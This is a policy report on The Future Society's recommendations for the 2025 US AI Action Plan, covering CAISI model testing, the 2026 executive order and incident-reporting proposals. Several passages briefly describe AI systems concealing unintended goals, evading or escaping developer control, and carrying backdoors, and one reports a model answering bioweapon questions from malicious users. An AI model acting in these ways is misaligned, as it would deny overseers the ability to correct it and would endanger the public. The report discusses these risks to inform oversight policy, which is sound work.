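# The Future Society's 2025 recommendations for the US AI Action Plan

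## The White House consultation and The Future Society's submission

In February 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for a national plan on artificial intelligence. The Future Society (TFS), an independent nonprofit that works on AI governance, sent its recommendations in March. TFS wanted the federal government to be able to evaluate frontier AI, which means testing the most capable general-purpose models for their abilities and dangers. It also wanted a way to report AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes harm, and it wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries. On 23 July 2025 the administration published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which touches on all three subjects, though often with different aims.

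### From executive order to request for information

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and that day revoked Executive Order 14110, the main AI policy of the Biden administration. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "AI dominance" and gave the president's science adviser, the White House "AI and Crypto Czar" and the National Security Advisor 180 days to produce a plan for doing so.

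On 6 February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) sought public input on the plan through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). A request for information is a notice in which a US agency invites written comments from anyone interested. The agency does not have to follow the comments, and in this case the government promised only to take them "into consideration".

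In the notice, the government asked for the "highest priority policy actions" and suggested some twenty topics, including chips, data centres, energy, open-source development, cybersecurity, procurement, export controls and international collaboration. Respondents could also raise other relevant topics. Each person or organisation could send one response of at most 15 pages by the end of 15 March, a little over five weeks after the notice appeared. Every response had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse its contents "without attribution", so ideas in the plan may be hard to trace to their source.

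An office of NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates computing research, collected the comments. NITRD (2025) published them on 24 April and planned to use them again when updating the government's strategic plan for AI research. The published set contains 10,068 responses, after NITRD removed duplicates and comments that did not address the request.

### The Future Society and what it sent

TFS began at the Harvard Kennedy School in 2014 and now works in both the United States and Europe. On its *Press Room* page, it states its mission as "to align AI through better governance". The September 2025 press coverage it lists there includes stories on the European Union's rules for powerful AI systems and on a call at the UN General Assembly for binding safeguards. An organisation working on those questions would have had reason to care about US policy, since most of the leading AI developers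 are American.

The text of the March 2025 submission did not turn up on TFS's website or in searches, so this account relies on its three themes. Its authors, exact length and full list of recommendations remain unconfirmed, though the consultation rules limited it to 15 pages. The government's list of suggested topics included international collaboration. It did not name model testing or incident reporting, but "risks" and "technical and safety standards" were broad enough to cover both.

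TFS's later work suggests that its interest in AI incidents and international coordination went beyond the White House consultation. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes two closed-door sessions at the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI governance that TFS convenes. In one, experts discussed diplomatic routes to enforceable "red lines", thresholds that mark a risk as unacceptable. In the other, they discussed what institutions would need in order to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents. These later discussions don't establish what the March 2025 submission said.

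### What the other respondents asked for

Most responses to the consultation were about copyright. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations from every response and sort them by topic. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent 9,313 of the 10,068 responses, or about 93%. Around 95% of those concerned AI and copyright, and many focused on the effects on artists. More than 90% were very short, negative in tone and offered no substantive policy advice.

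The policy proposals came largely from organisations. IFP identified 721 responses from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations, an average of between six and seven per response. The table gives IFP's counts for the eight of its twenty topics that it described in detail. One recommendation could fall under several topics. Software did the sorting, so the counts are better read as proportions than as exact totals.

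| Topic | Recommendations | Example of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | Faster permits for the energy projects AI needs |
| Security | 721 | Security standards for frontier AI labs |
| Talent and education | 662 | Immigration reform to attract AI specialists |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | Standard risk tests and incident reporting |
| Government procurement | 476 | Quicker approval of AI products for federal use |
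| Basic science | 462 | More federal money for fundamental AI research |
| Export controls | 194 | A larger budget for the agency that enforces them |
| Open source | 156 | Funding for open models |

Two of TFS's three themes belong under "evidence of risks", which accounts for roughly one recommendation in eight. The requests that IFP grouped there include a system for continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and full funding for a federal hub of experts, such as the AI Safety Institute, to test models. That institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Many other submissions made similar requests, but IFP found that frontier AI developers, whose models the government would be testing, tended to avoid evidence of risks and write about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement. "Global engagement" sounds similar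 to TFS's third theme, but it can just as easily mean selling American AI abroad as agreeing on safety measures with other governments.

Analysts who read only a selection of the responses formed different impressions of what respondents wanted. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, written in March, before the government had published the comments, identified five shared themes: export controls and infrastructure investment, regulatory frameworks, ethical development, safety and security, and intellectual property. Public Knowledge's *Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan* found agreement across sectors on strengthening public research capacity. Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan* described the general advice as putting risk management and human rights first. All of these themes appeared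 in the responses, but which ones looked like the consensus depended a good deal on which submissions an analyst had read, so IFP's fuller count is the safer guide.

Two submissions dated 14 March, the day before the deadline, took very different positions. Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) opens with a demand that the United States accelerate AI development. The group argued that "permissionless" development, in which nobody needs official approval to build a system, is key to the country's economy and security. It placed AI alongside earlier inventions such as agriculture, writing, the steam engine and the telephone.

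The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from advanced technology, submitted *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025). *Recommendations* proposed a moratorium on developing future AI systems that could escape human control, including systems able to improve or copy themselves, and a compulsory off-switch for all advanced AI. The institute's summary of the submission adds a ban on models with superhuman powers of persuasion. The moratorium appears under a heading about protecting the presidency from losing power to an out-of-control AI, which gives some idea of how respondents tailored their requests to the White House.

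TFS's themes lie between these two positions. A federal capacity to test frontier models, or a channel for reporting their failures, would be of little use unless companies kept making such models. But both measures are also based on the premise that the government needs to know more about those models than companies choose to publish, and a strict advocate of permissionless development might well see them as the first step towards requiring a licence.

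### The Action Plan and its legal standing

Michael Kratsios (director of OSTP), David Sacks (AI and Crypto Czar), and Marco Rubio (acting as national security adviser) signed the plan. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan at the White House, wrote on the day of its release that it lists steps the government can take "with existing funding and statutory authorities" over the following one to three years (Ball 2025, *America's AI Action Plan*).

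In AGORA's copy of the text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), each pillar is divided into short chapters. Each chapter opens with a paragraph or two of argument, followed by a bulleted list headed "Recommended Policy Actions". Many of the bullets name the agency that should take the lead, though others don't. The first bullet assigns OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI.

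The plan has little legal force of its own. An executive order required it, but it is not itself an executive order, as AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* points out. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described its key proposals as "just that — proposals", limited to the tools that federal agencies already have. The plan's recommendations give agencies no new money or powers, and do not by themselves oblige companies to do anything. Trump signed three executive orders to coincide with the launch, which put some of the recommendations into effect. For the rest, Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, judged that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what the agencies did. A TFS theme in the plan is therefore an instruction to officials, and its inclusion does not show that they carried it out.

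The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, put that question to the whole document a year later. (It counted 103 recommendations; the White House had spoken of "over 90".) As of 27 August 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the record stood like this:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed, with a public administrative output | 7 |
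| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The Wilson Center called this significant progress, and a majority of the recommendations had moved, though that majority includes those only partly carried out. Most of the evidence consists of guidance, requests for information, task forces and programme announcements, and the Wilson Center found the record strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. OSTP, for example, issued its request for information about burdensome regulations in September 2025. But the government has not created the financial market in computing power that the plan proposed, where start-ups and academics could buy capacity without long contracts. Outsiders could not verify 33 of the recommendations, though some of that work may be happening out of public view, particularly where it concerns national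 security.

### Why agreement does not show influence

Several organisations found their own ideas in the plan. MacKenzie, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, listed proposals that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had shared with the administration, including federal capacity for AI incident response and the evaluation of models for national security risks. These two proposals closely match two of TFS's three themes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, likewise noted that the plan incorporated several priorities from its response. In the *IST Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology said it was "heartened" to see many of its key issues reflected in the executive orders.

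All of them may be right that the plan resembles their proposals, but the resemblance doesn't show which of them influenced it. The consultation produced 4,784 recommendations and the plan contains about a hundred, so an organisation that made half a dozen sensible proposals would probably have found at least one match. Some of the ideas were also already present in government. The AI Safety Institute existed before the consultation opened, so officials already knew that a government might test models. Ball said that comments from agencies had "sharpened, refined, and strengthened" the plan, so an idea could have come from a department that had not read TFS's response.

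There is still some evidence that the comments, taken together, influenced the plan. CSET judged that the plan incorporates many of the respondents' recommendations. Ball thanked the thousands of people who had commented and called their input "essential", though a drafter's thanks on launch day are weak evidence. Many organisations making the same request may also have persuaded the drafters where one would not have. In that case, TFS would deserve some of the credit, but nobody could measure how much.

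Crediting TFS in particular would require more specific evidence, such as a drafter's recollection of its submission or a mechanism in the plan that only TFS had proposed. The plan's text is unlikely to establish whether TFS influenced it, because every respondent agreed in advance that the government could use its ideas without naming it.

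## Federal testing of frontier AI models

Only the broad theme of TFS's evaluation proposal is certain. It is unconfirmed which body would run the tests, which models and dangers they would cover, how much access developers would give, and what would follow from a bad result. Other respondents discussed these points at length, and the government has since settled some of them in practice. By late 2026 it was asking companies to share powerful models before release and had forced Anthropic, a leading developer, to withdraw two models. The small office that tests models for the government played only a minor part in the decision to force the withdrawals.

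### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. AISI could not require developers to provide their models, so it relied on voluntary agreements with companies. One of them, Anthropic, urged the White House in its submission to keep the institute and build on those agreements (Anthropic, 2025). *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) says Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to share safety test results with the government. That requirement ended when Trump revoked the order.

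In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned AISI into CAISI and narrowed its work. According to the copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki, CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable" national security risks (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons) and leave aside broader harms to society. It would also examine foreign systems for backdoors (hidden means of access or control). Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the centre who said it had carried on testing frontier models as before, so the break was less sharp than dropping "safety" from the name had suggested.

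### How a model gets tested

If a company keeps its model on its own servers, CAISI needs the company's agreement to test it. Anyone can download an openly released model, so the government can test a Chinese system such as DeepSeek R1 without its developer's help.

Testers have to find out separately whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether it will share that knowledge with someone who plainly means harm. For example, in Anthropic's tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intentions were obviously malicious, but Anthropic did not think R1 had capabilities that mattered directly for national security. A more capable model that refused as rarely would be much more worrying.

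Government help matters most in judging whether a model's knowledge is dangerous. In its *FMF Response* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, pointed out that the government has expertise and intelligence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons that nobody outside it has. A company can hire a biologist to check whether an answer is correct, but it can't easily find out whether the answer supplies a step that a real weapons programme has been missing. Tests that draw on secret information also need secure computers, which is why Anthropic asked for federal access to classified cloud and on-site computing.

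CAISI gives its findings to the developer and can brief officials. It also used to publish some assessments, but the administration stopped this in June 2026, according to Transformer. Neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government is legally required to act on the findings. A developer that receives a bad result can fix the model, delay it or release it anyway.

### What other respondents proposed

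Respondents disagreed most about whether that last option should remain open. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported voluntary tests by government experts before and after release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) wanted to empower AISI to protect national security. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, concentrated on standards for such measurements in its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025). ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, called for a full regulator in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025).

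| Submission | Who would test or oversee | Main dangers | What could follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Government experts, working with developers | CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks | No stated consequence |
| Anthropic | AISI, with NIST and security agencies designing tests | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, other security risks | Evidence for making tests compulsory |
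| Americans for Responsible Innovation | AISI | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Advice to the White House; separate safeguard rules for government contractors |
| METR | Developers, following formal standards | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, automated AI research, evading control | Possible later duties on security and outside oversight |
| ControlAI | An independent regulator | Superintelligence, self-improvement, escape from human control | Refusal of a licence, or an order to shut down |

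METR's list of dangers is broader than those of Anthropic, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Frontier Model Forum. As well as weapons tests, which measure how much a model could help a malicious person, METR wanted developers to test whether a model could work alone for long periods, automate AI research or undermine the controls on it. It thought AI systems would "plausibly" end up with goals that nobody intended and conceal them, a problem that tests designed only around terrorists and hackers could miss completely.

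Anthropic argued that developers should have to test for critical national security risks if there is evidence that their systems pose them. The government would first need to be able to produce and weigh that evidence, so Anthropic put building this capacity ahead of writing the rule. That order is sensible if there is time, but ControlAI believed that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can might be only two to four years away, and that nobody knew how to make such a system safe. If so, waiting for proof of danger could mean acting too late.

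ControlAI therefore proposed three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and would have to submit a plan for managing risks and shutting the system down. Data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second would need another. A data centre at that limit would take about three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule would cover facilities far too small to train a frontier model quickly. The third licence would cover applications built on licensed models. Commissioners from both parties would run the regulator, industry fees could fund it, and an expert board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

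Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring any laboratory with a state-of-the-art model and a government contract to demonstrate strong safeguards against helping to make weapons of mass destruction. It suggested the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test that Scale AI developed with the Center for AI Safety, as one way to check. The proposal needed no new regulator, and the White House could impose the requirement quickly, but a developer that didn't want federal business could ignore it.

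### What the Action Plan gave CAISI to do

The Action Plan kept CAISI and gave it many tasks. According to AGORA's copy, CAISI is to lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, with help from agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Testing American models is partly a way to forecast foreign threats. The Action Plan argues that because the United States leads in AI, dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

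CAISI also has to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, compare American and foreign capabilities, and study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. It must help publish guidance so that agencies can run their own evaluations, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. The White House told CAISI and other agencies to prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers.

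Much of this resembles Anthropic's submission. The company's request for national security tests and the plan's instruction to CAISI both contain the phrase "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Anthropic said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its response. The shared wording suggests that the plan drew on the submission, though officials and companies often use that phrase.

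Reactions to the plan were warmer than many had expected. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "cautiously promising" in Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed its support for the science of evaluation, which the institute considered still in its infancy. *White House's AI Action Plan Fails to Say Who Will Do the Work*, by the retired rear admiral Montgomery (2025), was harsher, calling the plan vague and many of its parts incomplete or unrealistic. The title's complaint doesn't quite fit model testing, where the plan repeatedly names CAISI.

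Because the AI Action Plan created no new powers, developers do not have to submit models for testing, and CAISI cannot delay a release. The plan comes closest to giving test results legal weight when it suggests that regulators should, over time, "explore the use of evaluations" when applying existing law. It includes METR's concern about models evading control as a subject for research, while its instruction to test frontier models focuses on weapons, cyberattacks and security vulnerabilities.

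### Money, staff and influence

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the other $5 million comes from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. The Institute for Progress recommends $84 million a year, which would bring CAISI's funding close to that of Britain's AI Security Institute. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

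The difference seems to show in the results. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The comparison is imperfect, since CAISI may have reported problems privately, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Hiring is difficult as well. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, noted in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that federal pay stops at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even for median AI talent. It also complained that CAISI is underfunded and has no basis in statute. Because no law establishes CAISI, a later administration could reorganise or close it, much as Lutnick renamed it.

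CAISI has respected technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, but its political position is weaker. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation.

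### The executive order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

By spring 2026 some officials were considering much stronger oversight. According to Just Security, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". Trump was due to sign an order in May but withdrew the draft hours before the ceremony, over fears that it would slow American companies in their competition with China.

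Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. One commentator, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, found it almost identical to the leaked draft, except that the voluntary review before release had shrunk from 90 days to 30. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies build a classified benchmark for measuring a model's hacking abilities, then design a framework through which a developer may ask whether its unreleased model qualifies for review. Nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a clause that NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats as the most important in the text.

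The order therefore covers much less than the Action Plan. Its benchmark leaves out biological and chemical weapons and most of the dangers on METR's list.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to technology, against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the Mythos 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the controls, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

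OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirmed that the framework focuses on hacking. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September over documents about the framework. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release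 Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had then declined to hand over the key documents.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them, and a detailed hacking test might itself help hackers. Secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify, because companies and the public need to know who decides, by what standard and how quickly, and publishing that information would not help hackers.

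### Whether this amounts to licensing

Several analysts think the government has created a licensing system while denying it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also calls the result licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) considers the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proof of the licensing system its writer predicted when Trump signed the order.

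The June events are imperfect evidence for this because the framework did not yet exist. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export control law, and OpenAI restricted its release at the government's request. Still, these events show why a company might hesitate to decline a "voluntary" review, since the government has already taken one model off the market by other means.

Critics who agree on the description want opposite remedies. The commentator who compared the order with its leaked draft considered it a mistake because it prepares for licensing. The NYU Stern Center considers that preparation the order's main achievement and wants the review to be binding. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls the existing arrangement arbitrary and "post-hoc". This last criticism is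 the most persuasive, because an ordinary licence applicant can read the rules in advance and learn why an application failed, while AI developers could do neither in June 2026.

### Bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June 2026, would write CAISI's existing functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more money, but a House rule prevented them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would also commission a study of whether CAISI needs more powers and should leave NIST. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that under the bill CAISI could do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

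Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan went further in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations. Most Democrats objected to how broadly the draft would override state laws. Their opposition left it with almost no chance of passing in this Congress, and its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

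Some in the industry now also support a stronger CAISI. In a June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed making it the federal government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety".

### Delay and the tester's capacity

Opponents of compulsory testing worry mainly about speed. Loesel considers voluntary testing through CAISI sufficient, and Stratfor warned that the restrictions of June 2026 could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models. A month's wait matters in an industry that releases models so often. But the voluntary system has also caused delays, and Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best models without a warning that would have let it plan ahead. A compulsory test with published criteria and a fixed time limit might well be easier on developers than the current system.

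The time limit would let models through untested if CAISI were understaffed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. It argued that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. Without a deadline, however, an understaffed CAISI could delay models simply by being slow. Congress would therefore need to pay for the testers before a duty to submit models could do much good, and $20 million a year is unlikely to be enough.

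## Reporting AI incidents to the government

TFS asked the White House in March 2025 for a way to report AI incidents, but the details of that request are unconfirmed. On 23 December 2025, Caroline Jeanmarie, TFS's director of US AI governance, described a fuller proposal for a national incident database in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. Companies would have to report events with serious consequences, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting operational failures and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) would be voluntary.

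Jeanmarie argued that the government usually hears about AI failures from the news, whereas aviation and medicine have official reporting channels. Without a central record, a company that sees a strange failure has no good way to find out whether others have seen it. Bloomberg added that incidents in a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. The OECD collects its incidents from news reports, so some of the rise may come from journalists taking more interest in AI.

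In published remarks, Jeanmarie does not specify an agency to receive reports, a deadline or an investigator. Other people's proposals are the best guide to what a working system would need on those points.

### What counts as an incident

A compulsory system needs a definition that a company can apply quickly, often before it knows what went wrong. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, its report on a session of 36 experts at the Athens Roundtable in December 2025, collects four existing definitions. They differ on whether anybody has to suffer harm:

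- The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, human rights violations or damage to property. It uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident.
- The AI Incident Database, an open-source project, accepts any "alleged harm or near-harm event", including unverified claims.
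- The EU AI Act limits "serious incidents" to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- California's SB 53 covers severe harms, such as help in making weapons of mass destruction, and also models that evade their developer's control.

The participants in Athens also disagreed about whether to include deliberate misuse, such as deepfake fraud, where the system works as its maker intended. Some wanted to include gradual effects on society, such as rapid job losses from automation. TFS's December categories settle part of this disagreement. A chatbot that helped someone make a nerve agent would presumably fall under compulsory reporting even if the software had worked normally, while job losses would not.

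A reporting duty is harder to apply to deaths. If someone who confided in a chatbot later dies by suicide, the OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly" could cover the case, but the developer may never learn of the death, let alone what part its product played. Companies could not follow a rule to report every death involving AI, so the duty would have to depend on what a company knows or has good reason to believe.

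The Center for Data Innovation's *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities* (2024) proposed a lighter system in which companies would report only tangible harm, in many cases to existing databases. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, would record when AI had made a product unsafe, and the AI Safety Institute would combine the data from different sectors. Bloomberg lists the center among supporters of a national database, but its proposal is much narrower than TFS's. It would save companies from reporting the same event twice, but it would leave out near misses. It could also leave out failures of general-purpose chatbots, which often have no sector regulator to record them.

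### Who reports, who investigates and who learns

The developer of a model understands how it works, but the hospital or bank using it is more likely to see the harm. TFS's Athens report points out that confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically keep each from seeing the other's data. A reporting duty that applied only to developers would therefore miss some of the most useful evidence. Jeanmarie spoke of "companies", which could include both developers and their customers.

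Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a wholly voluntary system. In January 2025, before the White House consultation began, *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) asked Congress to create a national AI Incident Reporting Hub. An earlier version of the proposal, published by the Federation of American Scientists, used the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards, so the hub would have accepted reports of dangerous capabilities as well as confirmed harm. Such a broad definition puts little burden on companies when reporting is voluntary, but the companies with the most embarrassing failures would also have the most reason not to report them.

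The Future of Life Institute took the opposite approach in its submission. Van Beek proposed that NIST issue instructions on what companies must report, alongside a whistleblower programme for the AI industry. The programme would support the reporting duty, because a company that fails to report an incident may be the only one that knows about it, and hiding an incident is riskier when employees can safely speak up. TFS's Athens report similarly recommends that lawmakers protect people who warn of foreseeable AI harms, and make non-disclosure agreements void when companies use them to stop such warnings reaching the authorities.

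*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine reporting systems in other industries to see which design choices might suit AI. It offers a framework of seven dimensions, starting with the system's policy goal, but doesn't prescribe one model. It also discusses near misses, the roles of compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels, and how to learn from reports. By these standards, TFS's design is clearest about which reports should be compulsory and much less clear about what happens after they are filed.

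Aviation, Jeanmarie's comparison, shows why the choice of agency matters. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates pilots, but NASA collects their confidential reports of safety problems, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. A pilot can therefore admit a mistake to NASA without reporting it directly to the regulator. An equivalent system for AI might send compulsory reports to an agency with enforcement powers and near misses to a technical body such as NIST. TFS has not publicly proposed this division, but it would suit TFS's two kinds of report well.

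Jeanmarie expected companies to investigate root causes themselves once they saw several similar incidents in the database. That may be enough for a harmless malfunction, but few people would want the company responsible for a death to be the only investigator. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposed an agency that would investigate incidents and make safety recommendations. It also proposed collecting reports from ordinary citizens alongside compulsory and voluntary reports. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would also use incident reports to improve AI providers' security and safety procedures.

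To show which systems are safest, TFS's database would need data on how much people use each model as well as a list of incidents. Without usage data, a popular and fairly safe model would look worse than a dangerous one with few users. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg that people trust flying because the government knows how safe it is per mile. Companies may regard their usage data as a trade secret.

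Some developers already share information privately. The Future of Life Institute (2025) described an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but found few details about how members use it. Because the agreement is between developers, it does little for a hospital that wants to know whether other hospitals have had the same problem.

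### What the Action Plan provides

Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes, as the Frontier Model Forum (2026) pointed out, but people often confuse them. The Action Plan covers information sharing and incident response, but it neither requires anyone to report AI incidents nor sets up a national incident database.

The AI Action Plan's chapter on incidents calls for the government to "promote the development and incorporation of AI Incident Response actions" into existing doctrine and best practices, according to AGORA. NIST, including CAISI, is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to account for AI in emergency response teams' standards and equipment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is to revise its response playbooks to have agencies' security chiefs consult their AI chiefs and CAISI. Defence, homeland security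 and intelligence officials are to "encourage the responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information".

A separate chapter proposes an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among critical infrastructure sectors. Federal agencies would also tell private companies about known vulnerabilities. These are weaknesses that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has, so the government wouldn't learn from them how often AI systems fail or whom they hurt. The plan adds no rule requiring companies to disclose serious failures.

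TFS has read these provisions generously. Its Athens report says the plan recommended trusted intermediaries to receive information about incidents, accidents, near misses and hazards. The plan's text on the AI-ISAC mentions only "AI-security threat information and intelligence", which would not obviously include an accident with no attacker. The centre's scope could still grow. Christopher Covino of IAPS welcomed it as part of the "nervous system" for AI threats that his organisation had recommended.

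The plan addresses one weakness that the Athens participants identified. They thought many organisations had response plans that staff had not practised, and that nobody had tested communications under realistic conditions. Aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, require regular exercises. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also recommended stronger links between the agencies that would have to coordinate a response.

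But trained responders can't help with an incident they haven't heard about, and the Athens report found that most incidents come to light through journalism, social media and lawsuits. It also warned that reporting rules without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them". Some AI failures could spread too quickly for any detection and response system to stop, no matter how early they were reported. A national database would be more useful for recurring problems than for a sudden catastrophe.

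### The bills of 2026

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that "reportable activity" had occurred. They could send an incomplete report and add details later. If the risk were imminent or ongoing, they would have to report faster, and the department would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving the report. Fines could reach $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence.

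The title is slightly misleading, because much of what developers would report is not an incident in the ordinary sense. The list includes capabilities that could seriously assist cyberattacks or weapons development, and evidence that a model can speed up AI research unprompted. A developer might have to report to the government because of its own test results, before anything had gone wrong. The list also covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and attempts by a model to escape human control. TFS puts deaths first among its examples, but a death is not reportable in itself.

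While TFS would make reporting near misses voluntary, Moran's bill would require developers to report one if it involved a listed danger, would have posed a serious risk, and caused no harm only for reasons unrelated to their safeguards. The requirement makes sense because an event that ended safely through luck is as informative as one that ended badly. But it could be difficult to enforce, because a company can usually claim that its safeguards helped prevent harm.

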